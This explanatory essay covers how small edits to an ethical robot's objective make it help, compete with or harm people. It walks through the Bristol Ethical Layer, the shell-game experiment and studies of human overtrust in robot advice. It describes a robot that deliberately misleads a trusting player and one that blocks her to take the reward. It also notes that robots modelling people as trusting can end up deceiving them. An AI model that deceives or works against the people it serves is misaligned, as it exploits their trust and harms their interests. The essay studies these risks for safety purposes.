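# Can a small change to an ethical robot's objective make it compete with or harm people?

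## What an ethical robot is and how it picks an action

An ethical robot is one that represents ethical rules or values explicitly and uses them to choose its actions. Such robots belong to machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy in which researchers try to give machines standards of conduct as well as skills. The engineer Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England built several prototypes that predict how each possible action would affect a nearby person and use those predictions to choose what to do.

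Vanderelst and Winfield, two of the people behind this design, described a weakness in it in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). They changed one line of code in a robot that helped a player win a game, and the robot tried to get the reward for itself. Another change to the same line made it steer the player towards losing. How alarming these results are depends on what the line does and how the rest of the robot works.

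### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, sorts machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not its makers intended this, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, but neither contains ethical principles. An explicit ethical agent applies general rules to the ethically relevant facts of a situation to work out what to do, even when the rules conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

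For the question of what a small edit can do, the line between implicit and explicit agents matters most. With a cash machine, the designers did the ethical thinking in advance and left behind a device that behaves acceptably. In an explicit agent some of that thinking happens while the machine runs, so the standard it applies has to sit somewhere inside it, in a form that the program can read. Somebody could therefore rewrite it. (Implicit agents can go bad too. Moor gives the case of a home computer that a virus has turned into a source of spam, which he counts as an implicit *un*ethical agent.)

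There is some disagreement about how to classify the Bristol robots. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield classes his robot as an explicit ethical agent because it simulates the consequences of its possible actions and applies rules to choose among them. He claims no higher category, since the robot cannot justify its choices or adopt other rules, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) sets a stricter test. It classes a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes the best action as only an implicit agent, like a calculator. Under this test, an explicit agent needs enough autonomy in ethical judgement that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will comply.

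Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepted that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and that seems right for these machines. The disagreement is about how much credit the robot deserves, but on either view its values are in an identifiable piece of code, which makes a one-line change possible. Most machines in use are further from this design. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicit agents with hard-coded safety limits, and considers explicit agents still largely a research programme.

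### The decision loop

A Bristol-type robot chooses its actions by repeating four steps for as long as it runs. It generates a set of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each for itself and for the person, scores those outcomes, and uses the scores to select an action. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain the idea in *Towards an Ethical Robot* with the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

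The robot generates actions by listing what it can do. Here it can go ahead and to the left, go straight ahead, go ahead and to the right, or stand still. It then predicts where everyone would end up by running each action through an onboard simulator, which models the robot, the person and the surroundings. If the robot stands still, the person falls into the hole. If it goes ahead and to the right, it bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Finally, the robot scores each outcome for danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

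| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves her in the least danger. Her danger scores for the four actions are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4, which is to go ahead and to the right, even though it could have avoided a collision by standing still.

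Vanderelst and Winfield turned this scheme into an Ethical Layer, an add-on to an ordinary robot controller, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017). The layer simulates the actions open to the robot, scores the outcomes, and enforces or blocks actions accordingly. They used it to make a humanoid robot follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The layer gives each action a single number and selects the action with the highest number if its lead is big enough to matter. The function that produces the number is the robot's objective.

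Nearly all of the robot's ethics is in how it scores actions, if scoring includes the rule that gives the person's score priority over the robot's. Vanderelst and Winfield say that the ethical rules their robot follows depend on how the evaluation step combines the simulated results into one value. The ethics is consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the Bristol robots measure how close any human is to danger and how close the robot is to danger and to its goal.

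The simulator, by contrast, only forecasts what will happen. Its forecast that a person will end up in the hole is the same whether the robot is meant to save her or harm her.

The first two steps are not entirely neutral. If the list of actions leaves out interception, no scoring rule can produce a rescue, and the designers of the Ethical Layer made interception easy by listing three points along the person's predicted path. The forecast also covers only what the designers chose to model. But neither step ranks one outcome above another, so the robot's values can change without changing either step.

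### Objectives, constraints and three kinds of robot

Designers can also put ethics into a robot as a constraint, a rule that forbids or requires actions regardless of their score. Suppose a robot floor cleaner is working near a staircase with a toddler nearby, a case that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also discuss. Its objective awards 10 points for cleaning the patch at the top of the stairs and deducts 1,000 for knocking the child down them. If the simulator estimates a 0.5% chance of a fall, the expected loss is 5 points, which leaves an expected score of 5, so the cleaner goes ahead. Now suppose a constraint forbids any movement within a metre of a child near stairs. The cleaner rules out the action before it scores anything, so even a much larger reward for cleaning would not change the decision.

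The constraint is clearly the better protection against this danger, but it only rules out actions. The cleaner will not push the toddler, but it will also do nothing when she crawls towards the top step by herself. The constraint would even forbid the rescue, since blocking her way means going near her. An objective that includes the child's safety can handle this case, because blocking her scores better than letting her fall.

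The Bristol designs combine a constraint with an objective. Winfield, writing on Robohub, describes the simulating part of the robot as a governor that inhibits bad actions and specifies "what not to do", which sounds like a constraint. But the rule for the hole selects the action that is least dangerous for the person, which is what an objective does.

A robot's objective also lets us classify its conduct towards people without guessing at motives. A robot is prosocial if its score rises when the person's outcome improves. It is competitive if it scores only its own outcome and so takes what the person also wants. It is aggressive if its score rises when the person's outcome gets worse, even if the robot gains nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield's game experiment has one robot of each kind.

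An objective is easy to misread from behaviour alone, as the table for the hole shows. If the robot uses only the column for its own danger, going left and standing still tie at 0, so it does one or the other and the person falls. If it instead uses her column upside down, so that more danger to her means a higher score, she falls again. Going left, standing still and driving straight ahead into the hole after her now all tie, because this objective ignores the robot's own safety. An onlooker who saw either robot stand still could not tell which objective it had. The robot that considers only its own danger is not competing with her here, since competition requires something both want but only one can have, and the hole offers nothing that both could want.

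### The robot and the hole

Winfield and colleagues tested the scheme on e-pucks, which are small mobile robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A, named after Asimov, ran the decision loop. Robot H acted as a proxy human. It could not sense the hole and drove straight toward it, turning only to avoid obstacles. Twice a second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds into the future.

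There were too many moves to fill in a table by hand, so the software calculated the scores. One formula favoured moves that brought A closer to its goal. A second, stronger formula favoured moves towards another robot, but only when the simulation showed that robot in danger.

When A was alone in the arena, it steered round the hole every time. When H was present, A left its route and cut across H's path, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned H away from the hole. A then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report a rescue in every run but don't say how many runs there were.

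They call the result a proof of principle, and the test conditions made success easier. An external tracking system supplied the positions of both robots, a laptop did the computing, and A's software had information about the hole from the start. The "human" was a robot that reliably swerves when something gets in its way, which people don't always do.

The team then added a second proxy human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the trial 33 times. According to Winfield's blog, robot A rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore rescued at least one in about 58% of runs, although he says there was clearly time to save one.

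Videos of the 14 failures show A setting off towards one robot, then turning towards the other, and losing the time it needed to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. The scores did not favour either H or H2, and the loop ran again every half second without taking its last decision into account, so a slight shift in position could reverse the choice. Luck also contributed to the successes, because the robots never started from exactly the same place or at the same moment, and sometimes the simulation detected the danger to one robot first, which broke the tie.

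A's objective was just as prosocial in the 14 failures as in the 19 successes, but the robot lacked a way to settle a tie and keep to the result. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. In their workshop slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) call the obvious fix, having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, "just as bad".

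## The shell-game experiment: one changed line, three different robots

In the shell-game experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield changed the robot's objective and kept the rest of the program fixed, whereas the robot at the hole had the same objective in every run.

They introduce the experiment with an imaginary scene. A woman is playing a shell game against a swindler, who has hidden a ball under one of the cups. Her robotic assistant, Walter, can see the ball with its X-ray vision, so it points to the right cup and stops her if she is about to choose a wrong one. To help her, Walter needs a model of her that includes two facts: she tends to follow its suggestions, and she would rather win money than lose it. Both facts would be just as useful to a robot designed to make her lose.

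### The game in the laboratory

In the laboratory version, two buttons on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 m arena replaced the cups. The experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. The blue one was the assistant and ran a version of the Ethical Layer. The red one was the proxy human, or player, and had no such layer. Either robot could press a button by walking onto it, and received a reward for the correct button or a penalty for the wrong one.

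At the start of each trial, the experimenters told the assistant which button was correct, as a substitute for Walter's X-ray vision. The player, which was not told, walked towards a preset button, correct or not, and kept going unless the assistant pointed to the other button or blocked its path.

The assistant didn't have to find the player either. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second, and a desktop computer received the positions of the robots and the buttons. These conditions make sense for a test of the objective, because if the assistant had sometimes misjudged the player's position, it would have been hard to tell whether a bad result came from the changed line or from the misjudgement. But we can't learn from the experiment how often a robot that relied on its own senses would manage to help or harm someone.

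### How the assistant predicts the outcome

The assistant can do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. About once a second, the Ethical Layer predicts where both robots would end up after each of these five actions.

The software first infers the player's goal by assuming that the player is heading for the button most closely aligned with its direction of movement. If the buttons are 2 m apart and the player starts 1.5 m back from their midpoint, the directions to the two buttons differ by about 67 degrees, so the player could veer more than 30 degrees off course before the software inferred the wrong goal. This player walked straight to its button, which made the inference easy. A person who hesitated or wandered would be harder to predict.

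The software then extends both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths would bring the robots within 0.5 m of each other, it predicts that both will stop there, because their obstacle-avoidance code makes them do so. Otherwise, it predicts that each robot will reach its goal. This rule allows the assistant to block the player by getting to a button first.

Pointing works differently because the assistant stays where it is. The software predicts that the player will treat the indicated button as the correct one, abandon its current goal and go to that button. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the player to do this, so the prediction was bound to be right.

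### The line that changed

The layer turns each predicted outcome into a desirability value, q, with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is a robot's final distance in metres from the *wrong* button. q is about 0.076 when the robot ends up on that button, 0.5 when it is a quarter of a metre away, 0.924 at half a metre, and 0.999 at 1 m. Nearly all of the change therefore happens within half a metre of the wrong button.

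The software applies the formula twice to each outcome, once with the player's distance and once with the assistant's own. One line then combines the two results into the value that the assistant maximises. There were three versions of this line:

| Robot | Value that the assistant maximises |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's q |
| Competitive | The assistant's own q |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's q |

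All three programs compute both values. The ethical robot calculates how well it would do itself but ignores the result, so the competitive version needs no new knowledge or calculation. In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield called the competitive version "egoistic", which describes the changed line more exactly because the competition comes from the game, where both robots can gain from the same button.

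The layer then enforces the action with the highest value, but only if the highest and lowest values differ by more than 0.2.

### One trial by hand

In an example trial with the layout above, the buttons are 2 m apart, the assistant stands midway between them, and the player starts 1.5 m back and walks at the same speed as the assistant. (We assumed these distances to keep the arithmetic simple.) The left button is correct, but the player is heading for the right one.

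| Assistant's action | Where the player ends up | Player's q | Assistant's q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | On the wrong button | 0.076 | 0.999 |
| Walk to the left (correct) button | On the wrong button | 0.076 | 1.000 |
| Walk to the right (wrong) button | 0.5 m short of the wrong button | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| Point to the left (correct) button | On the correct button | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Point to the right (wrong) button | On the wrong button | 0.076 | 0.999 |

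The ethical robot uses the column for the player's q and points to the left button, which scores 1.000. Its second-best action is to walk onto the wrong button itself. That would keep the player half a metre away and spare the player the penalty, but the player wouldn't win and the ethical robot would take the penalty instead.

The competitive robot uses the last column and walks to the left button, although standing still, and so staying out of the game, scores only about 0.0006 less. The scores are this close because q measures distance from the wrong button, and a robot standing midway is already far enough away to get nearly full marks. The robot still acts because the 0.2 test compares the best action with the worst, not the second-best.

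For the aggressive robot, we put a minus sign in front of each value in the player's column. The highest value is now −0.076, and three actions share it: doing nothing, walking to the correct button, and pointing to the wrong one. The player loses in all three cases. Under Vanderelst and Winfield's published selection rule, the robot takes the action with the highest value, but the rule doesn't cover ties.

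If the player instead starts towards the left button, which is correct, the competitive robot again walks to the left button. The aggressive robot no longer faces a tie, because pointing to the wrong button is the only action that makes the player both lose its reward and end up near the wrong button. That action scores −0.076, and every other action scores about −1.

This time the tie is between actions of the ethical robot. Doing nothing, pointing to the correct button and walking to the wrong button all leave the player on the correct button, so they get the same score. Walking to the correct button blocks the player and takes the reward, but its q is lower by less than a millionth because the player stops about 1.8 m from the wrong button. So the "ethical" objective is, in effect, to keep the player away from the wrong button. In this game that nearly always helps the player win, but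 the formula hardly penalises the robot for blocking a player who was about to succeed.

In the laboratory, the assistant did nothing in both of the situations where the published rule leaves a tie. One plausible explanation is that doing nothing came first in the list of actions. Vanderelst and Winfield mention it first when they describe the five actions, and many standard routines for finding a maximum return the first of several equal entries. The code might show whether this explanation is right, but the 2016 preprint has only placeholders where the links to the code and data should be.

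The ties don't change whether the player wins, because all tied actions lead to the same result for the player, but they do affect how we describe the robots. Vanderelst and Winfield explain that the aggressive robot never approaches the correct button because it isn't motivated by its own gain. But its objective neither rewards nor penalizes its own gain, so when the player is already heading for the wrong button, the robot could walk to the correct one and collect the reward without losing any score.

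### What the three robots did

The results matched the scores. The table below gives them together with the outcome for a player that chooses its first button at random.

| Robot | Player starts towards the correct button | Player starts towards the wrong button | How often the player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Player wins | Player loses | Half the time |
| Ethical | Assistant does nothing, player wins | Assistant points to the correct button, player switches and wins | Always |
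| Competitive | Assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant walks to the correct button, player presses the wrong one | Never |
| Aggressive | Assistant points to the wrong button, player switches and loses | Assistant does nothing, player loses | Never |

(The row without an assistant was calculated, not tested.) In a blog post about the experiment, Winfield says the competitive robot heads for the wrong button when the player does. However, the plots in the paper show it going to the correct button, as the scores predict.

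Either altered robot is worse for the player than no robot at all. The player never wins with either one, but does worse with the aggressive robot if wrong answers are penalized. If the correct button earns 1 point, the wrong button loses 1 point and a blocked player gets 0, the player averages 1 point per game with the ethical robot and 0 alone. The average falls to −0.5 with the competitive robot, because the player is blocked in half of the games and presses the wrong button in the rest. It falls to −1 with the aggressive robot, because every game ends on the wrong button.

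The paper's plots show only three repetitions of each condition. This matters less than usual for the main claim, because the formula determines the robot's choice of action, as the worked trial shows. Repeating the trial mostly tests whether the tracking works and the robots walk and point as they should. The small number matters more for judging how reliable such a robot would be. A robot that did the right thing only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing it in all three repetitions.

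The assistant also didn't dither as the robot at the hole did. Once it has pointed to the correct button, the player turns towards that button, and in the next round of predictions the player is safe without further help. At the hole, moving towards one proxy human didn't make the other safer.

The two altered robots cause harm by different means. The competitive robot succeeds because it gets to the button first and the player stops half a metre away. If the player started closer to the button than the assistant, the player would win half its games as usual, and a person could step around a robot that comes up to her knee. The aggressive robot needs the player to believe it, but it doesn't need to be fast or large.

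The aggressive robot's strategy would fail against a player who was even a little suspicious, because the robot points only when the player is on the way to the correct button. A player who understood this could win every game by ignoring the robot when it points and changing buttons when it doesn't.

### How much depends on trust

Suppose a person follows the robot's pointing with probability p and otherwise keeps her random first choice. The ethical robot raises her chance of winning from 1/2 to (1 + p)/2, and the aggressive robot lowers it to (1 − p)/2. If she follows the pointing half the time, she wins 75% of her games with the ethical robot and 25% with the aggressive one. If she doesn't trust the robot at all, its pointing can't help or mislead her, and any increase in trust raises the possible harm as much as the possible help. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, the player always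 followed the pointing, so p was 1.

The assistant's program also relies on trust, because it assumes that pointing changes the player's mind. Without that assumption, the aggressive robot would have nothing useful to do when the player heads for the correct button. All five actions would score about −1, the difference between them would fall below 0.2, and the layer would let the player win. The ethical robot could still help by blocking a player who was heading for the wrong button.

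*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. It considers people who don't know a robot's objective and try to infer it from what the robot does, as when someone laying a table asks for two plates and the robot brings one. When the robot models people as trusting and has a different objective from theirs, it ends up misleading them, though no one programmed it to. The aggressive shell-game robot is a very simple case. Its code contains no instruction to deceive, and it points to the wrong button because its program predicts that the player will go there.

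### Do people follow misleading robots?

*Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) describes the closest test with real people. Forty-eight people bet chocolate coins on ten rounds of "Find the Lady", a card game played on a tablet in which they had to find one card among three after a shuffle. A small robot that looked like a desk lamp advised them by pressing one of three buttons. Its advice was always correct for half of the participants, but for the other half it was correct in the first nine rounds and wrong in the last, which was double or nothing.

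The researchers told participants that they were free to ignore the adviser, yet only one person in each group tested its advice. Those who got the bad tip lost all their winnings. Heimann Saadon and colleagues don't report exactly how many people followed the last tip, so we can't calculate p from this experiment, but p seems to have been high. The adviser had also earned participants' trust with nine good tips, which the aggressive shell-game robot never does.

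*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) reports numbers we can put into the formula. Forty Swedish high-school students answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, a topic they had covered in class. After each student answered a question, a robot with a humanlike face gave its own answer and four arguments for it, and the student then gave a final answer. The robot argued for the wrong answer on two of the questions.

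The students gave 80 answers to those two questions, and 45 of their first answers were correct. The robot talked them out of 34 of these. The other 35 were wrong, and the students kept all of them because the robot agreed. Correct answers fell from 56% to 14%. This is very close to what the aggressive robot did to its player, except that p was about 0.76 instead of 1. The team found no statistically significant difference in how readily students gave way to correct and incorrect arguments.

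This comparison calls for caution because the students' robot gave arguments, which are probably more persuasive than a pointing arm, and the students had nothing at stake. On four questions where the robot was right, students who had disagreed with it changed their minds 94.4% of the time when it sounded certain and 71.4% when it sounded unsure. The shell-game assistant can't express doubt, because its pointing looks the same whether it is right, wrong or lying.

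Having good evidence for the right answer doesn't fully protect people against a misleading robot. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) describes a geometry exercise in which all 22 students had already produced evidence for the correct solution when the robot proposed a wrong one. Three accepted the robot's solution at once, eleven accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it.

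In other experiments, people trusted robots much less or not at all. Bower, writing for *Science News*, describes a study in which 60 British adults judged the lengths of lines after hearing others' opinions. They usually went along with three human peers who agreed on a wrong answer, but this effect disappeared when the peers were robots. Children did conform to the robots, according to the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions*, which covers the same research.

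Much of this disagreement probably comes from how well people can check the answer for themselves. Anyone can see which of two lines is longer, but the person in a shell game can't see the ball and has no reason to prefer her own guess to the robot's advice. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) noted that earlier attempts to show conformity to groups of robots had failed, and designed a game with no objective answers to find out how truth and trust affect conformity. In a related experiment that Heimann Saadon and colleagues summarise, people matched words to pictures and changed their answers when three robots all chose the same picture.

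*Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a case in between. Participants collected bricks of different values. They could see a brick with the highest possible value, but the robot indicated a hidden one, which could not have been worth more. They picked the hidden brick about 30% of the time. They may have trusted the robot too much or been trying to be kind to it. At a p of 0.3, the aggressive robot would still cut a person's chance of winning from 50% to 35%.

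People also defer to robots when the decision is serious and the evidence is unclear. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants identified people as enemies or civilians in a simulation. They reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

*The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) used an actual shell game on a screen, with two Nao robots as advisers. A hidden operator controlled the robots, which sometimes disagreed with the participant and sometimes with each other. Participants were significantly more likely to trust the robots when both gave the same answer and it differed from the participant's. A second adviser can therefore protect a person from a single altered robot, but if both robots run the same altered code, their agreement makes the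 wrong answer more convincing.

### Does trust survive mistakes?

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led volunteers to a meeting room, in some cases going into the wrong room first and driving in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Even when the robot had guided them badly earlier, the volunteers followed it towards an exit at the back of the building instead of leaving by the marked door they had come in through.

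Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have led people to see the robot as an authority figure. In their earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

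A friendly manner can also make up for poor performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area for cubes with a robot dog. The dog was good at finding the right cubes in some groups and bad at it in others. It also either followed the student around and reacted to each find, or kept its distance. The students then solved nine visual puzzles while the dog recommended answers by standing next to them, which is similar to pointing at a button. On five of the puzzles, it stood next to a wrong answer.

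Students were warned that the robot dog was still in training and might make mistakes. They still followed the wrong recommendations about as often after working with an attentive but incompetent dog as after working with a competent one. They followed them less often only when the dog had been both incompetent and inattentive. An altered assistant could therefore gain the trust it needs by being attentive, even without a good record.

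Suspecting that someone has tampered with a robot may not stop people from following it either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered, and participants decided which to believe. They mostly trusted the robot and blamed the person's memory. Many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or third-party interference.

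After the last round of the card game, 16 of the 24 people who got the bad tip said that the adviser had worked with the dealer robot to cheat them, and this group had more negative attitudes towards robots in general than the group that got only good advice. The two robots had turned to each other and celebrated, which made the collusion easy to notice. People would probably soon stop believing a robot that misled them in every game. The adviser misled them only once, in the round where they could lose everything, and they had already lost their coins when they became suspicious.

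## How weights and signs in the objective decide between helping, competing and harming

Each version of the shell-game assistant that Vanderelst and Winfield built scored the outcome for only one of the two robots. A robot with a job to do usually needs to count both outcomes. One that put no weight on itself would flatten its battery to save someone a few steps, and one that put no weight on the people around it would be a poor assistant. The simplest way to mix the two outcomes is a weighted sum:

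U = s + w·h

Here s is the outcome for the robot, h is the outcome for the person, and w is the weight on the person's outcome. If w is 1, a point for her counts as much as a point for the robot. If w is 0, her outcome doesn't affect the robot's score, and if w is negative, her losses raise it. The competitive shell-game robot has a w of 0. The objectives of the ethical and aggressive robots leave out s, which amounts to making w so large, positive for the ethical robot and negative for the aggressive one, that s no longer matters.

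### One weight, five actions

Suppose a robot and a person are collecting parts from the same warehouse shelves. The robot can help by fetching parts for her, share the shelf with her, take the parts she was about to pick up, mislead her by pointing to an empty aisle, or do nothing. The table gives invented values of s and h for each action, and the score U for five weights.

| Action | s | h | w = 2 | w = 1 | w = 0 | w = −1 | w = −2 |
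|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Share | 6 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Take | 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Mislead | −1 | −10 | −21 | −11 | −1 | 9 | 19 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Best action* | | | *Help* | *Share* | *Take* | *Take* | *Mislead* |

The best action changes where the scores of two neighbouring actions are equal. Helping and sharing tie when 10w = 6 + 5w, so w = 1.2. Sharing and taking tie when 6 + 5w = 8 − 4w, so w is about 0.22. Taking and misleading tie at w = −1.5. The robot therefore helps if w is above 1.2, shares if it is between 0.22 and 1.2, takes if it is between −1.5 and 0.22, and misleads if it is below −1.5. It never does nothing, because doing nothing scores 0 and some other action always scores more.

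Between these points, the weight on the person's outcome can change a lot without changing what the robot does. The robot still shares when w falls by nearly three quarters, from 1.1 to 0.3. But a drop of less than a tenth, from 0.23 to 0.21, switches it from sharing to taking and lowers the person's outcome from +5 to −4.

The effect of a sign reversal also depends on the weight's starting value. Reversing w from 1 to −1 makes the robot take rather than mislead, because its own points still count in its objective. Compared with taking, misleading makes the person lose 6 more points but gets the robot 9 fewer, so it is worthwhile only if each point she loses is worth at least 1.5 to the robot. Reversing w from 2 to −2 therefore turns a helper into a deceiver. Reversing it from 0.2 to −0.2 changes nothing, since the robot was already taking.

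If the minus sign goes in front of the whole objective, a mistake that has also happened in training language models, the robot chooses the action that scores worst on its original objective. With w at 1, that action is to mislead the person. Self-interest no longer restrains the robot, because its own losses now count as gains too.

### When ignoring the person hurts her

With w at 0, the warehouse robot takes the parts and the person loses 4 points. But if there is nothing worth taking, the same robot shares the shelf because sharing is now best for itself, and she gains 5, even though its objective has not changed. Ignoring her leads to conflict only when the action that is best for the robot is bad for her.

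*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses three standard examples from game theory of how interests can clash. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to do an unpleasant job, and the worst result for both players is that neither does it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can settle for catching a hare alone.

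Applying the weighted objective to their payoffs gives the last two columns below, which show the value that w must exceed for a player to cooperate in a single round.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | w to cooperate with a cooperator | w to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 4, 1 | 2 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
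| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 each | 5, 2 | 1 each | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | 4, 1 | 2 each | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Cutting w from 1 to 0 changes the player's choice in four of the six cases. In the other two, a player who cares only about itself still volunteers when nobody else will and still joins a partner who is hunting the stag. Even a slightly malicious player, with w at −0.2, would do the same.

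The structure of the situation also affects how language models behave. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, a 2025 paper on language-model agents in moral dilemmas, every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that benefits everyone. This may be partly because players can make partial contributions to the pot, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma they must cooperate fully or not at all.

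### The same weight in people

Psychologists have for decades measured something very like w in people, called social value orientation. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (2024) defines it as the weight people give to their own and others' outcomes.

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a test with six main questions. In one of them, a person chooses an amount x between 50 and 100 to keep, and someone else gets 150 − x. The researchers average the amounts she gives herself and the other person over all six questions, subtract 50 from each average, and turn the ratio of the two into an angle. At 0° she cares only about herself, and at 45° she counts both people equally. The tangent of the angle estimates w. For example, Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) show a respondent at 22.8°, which corresponds to a weight of 0.42.

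The psychologists' labels don't quite match the ones for robots. Psychologists call a person with a w of 0 "individualistic", but a robot with the same objective counts as competitive. A person they call "competitive" has a w of −1, because she tries to maximise the gap between her own payoff and the other person's. A robot with that objective would count as aggressive.

Murphy and colleagues put the boundary between individualistic and prosocial people at 22.45°, or a w of about 0.41. The warehouse robot would count as individualistic at a w of either 0.3 or 0.2, but it shares at 0.3 and takes at 0.2. To predict what someone will do, we need to know their options as well as the label for their values.

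The conversion from angle to weight is rough because the six questions cover only some of the possible ways to divide the money. For example, a perfectly consistent competitor scores −16.26°, which would convert to a w of −0.29 instead of −1.

In a study of 56 people at a European university, Murphy and colleagues used this test and two older ones. On average, the tests classed 59% of participants as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and about 3% as competitive. Very few people seem to have a clearly negative weight, but changing one character in a robot's objective can make its weight negative.

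Knowing a person's weight isn't enough to predict what she will do. In a second study, 100 people took the test and then played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma for a chance to win real money. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. A weak correlation is partly what we should expect if a choice depends only on whether the weight is above or below a threshold. It may also reflect the difficulty of measuring people's values, which an engineer can avoid with a robot by reading its weight directly from its code. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* reports only moderate agreement between two widely used tests of people's values.

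### A short edit can be a large change

Changing w from 0.23 to 0.21 replaces one character of code, and changing it from 1 to −1 adds one, but the second edit changes the scores a hundred times as much. The number of characters or lines changed therefore indicates how easy an edit is to make or miss, but not how much it changes the objective.

A more useful measure is ε, the largest amount by which the edit changes any action's score. If the robot picks a new action after the edit, that action can score at most 2ε lower than the old one under the original objective.

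The proof is short. Let U be the original objective and V the edited one, and let a be the best action under U and b the best under V. Then:

U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because no score changes by more than ε, and the middle step holds because b is the best action under V.

Lowering w from 0.23 to 0.21 changes each score by 0.02 times h. The largest change is 0.2, for helping and misleading, so the loss can't exceed 0.4. Sharing scores 7.15 and taking scores 7.08 under the original objective, so the actual loss is 0.07.

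That is well within the limit, but the person has lost 9 points. At a weight of 0.23, those points count for only 2.07 in the objective, and the robot gains 2 points of its own by taking. The bound limits losses in the original objective, which gave her outcome little weight. If the objective were her outcome alone, as it is for the ethical shell-game robot, 2ε would also limit how much she could lose.

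*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for keeping trade-offs between values explicit instead of collapsing them into a single reward. In the warehouse example, an engineer who looked at s and h separately would see the edit move the person from +5 to −4, while the total score would show a drop of 0.07.

The bound also implies that an edit can't change the robot's choice if the best action leads the second-best by more than 2ε. When w is 1, sharing leads helping by 1 point, so any edit that moves every score by less than 0.5 leaves the robot sharing.

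The shell-game edits fall far outside this safe range. In the example trial where the player heads for the wrong button, replacing the player's q with the assistant's moves one score by 0.924, so the loss could be as high as 1.85. Since q only runs from 0 to 1, that limit gives no protection. The aggressive edit moves one score by 2. Both edits change very little code but change the objective about as much as possible.

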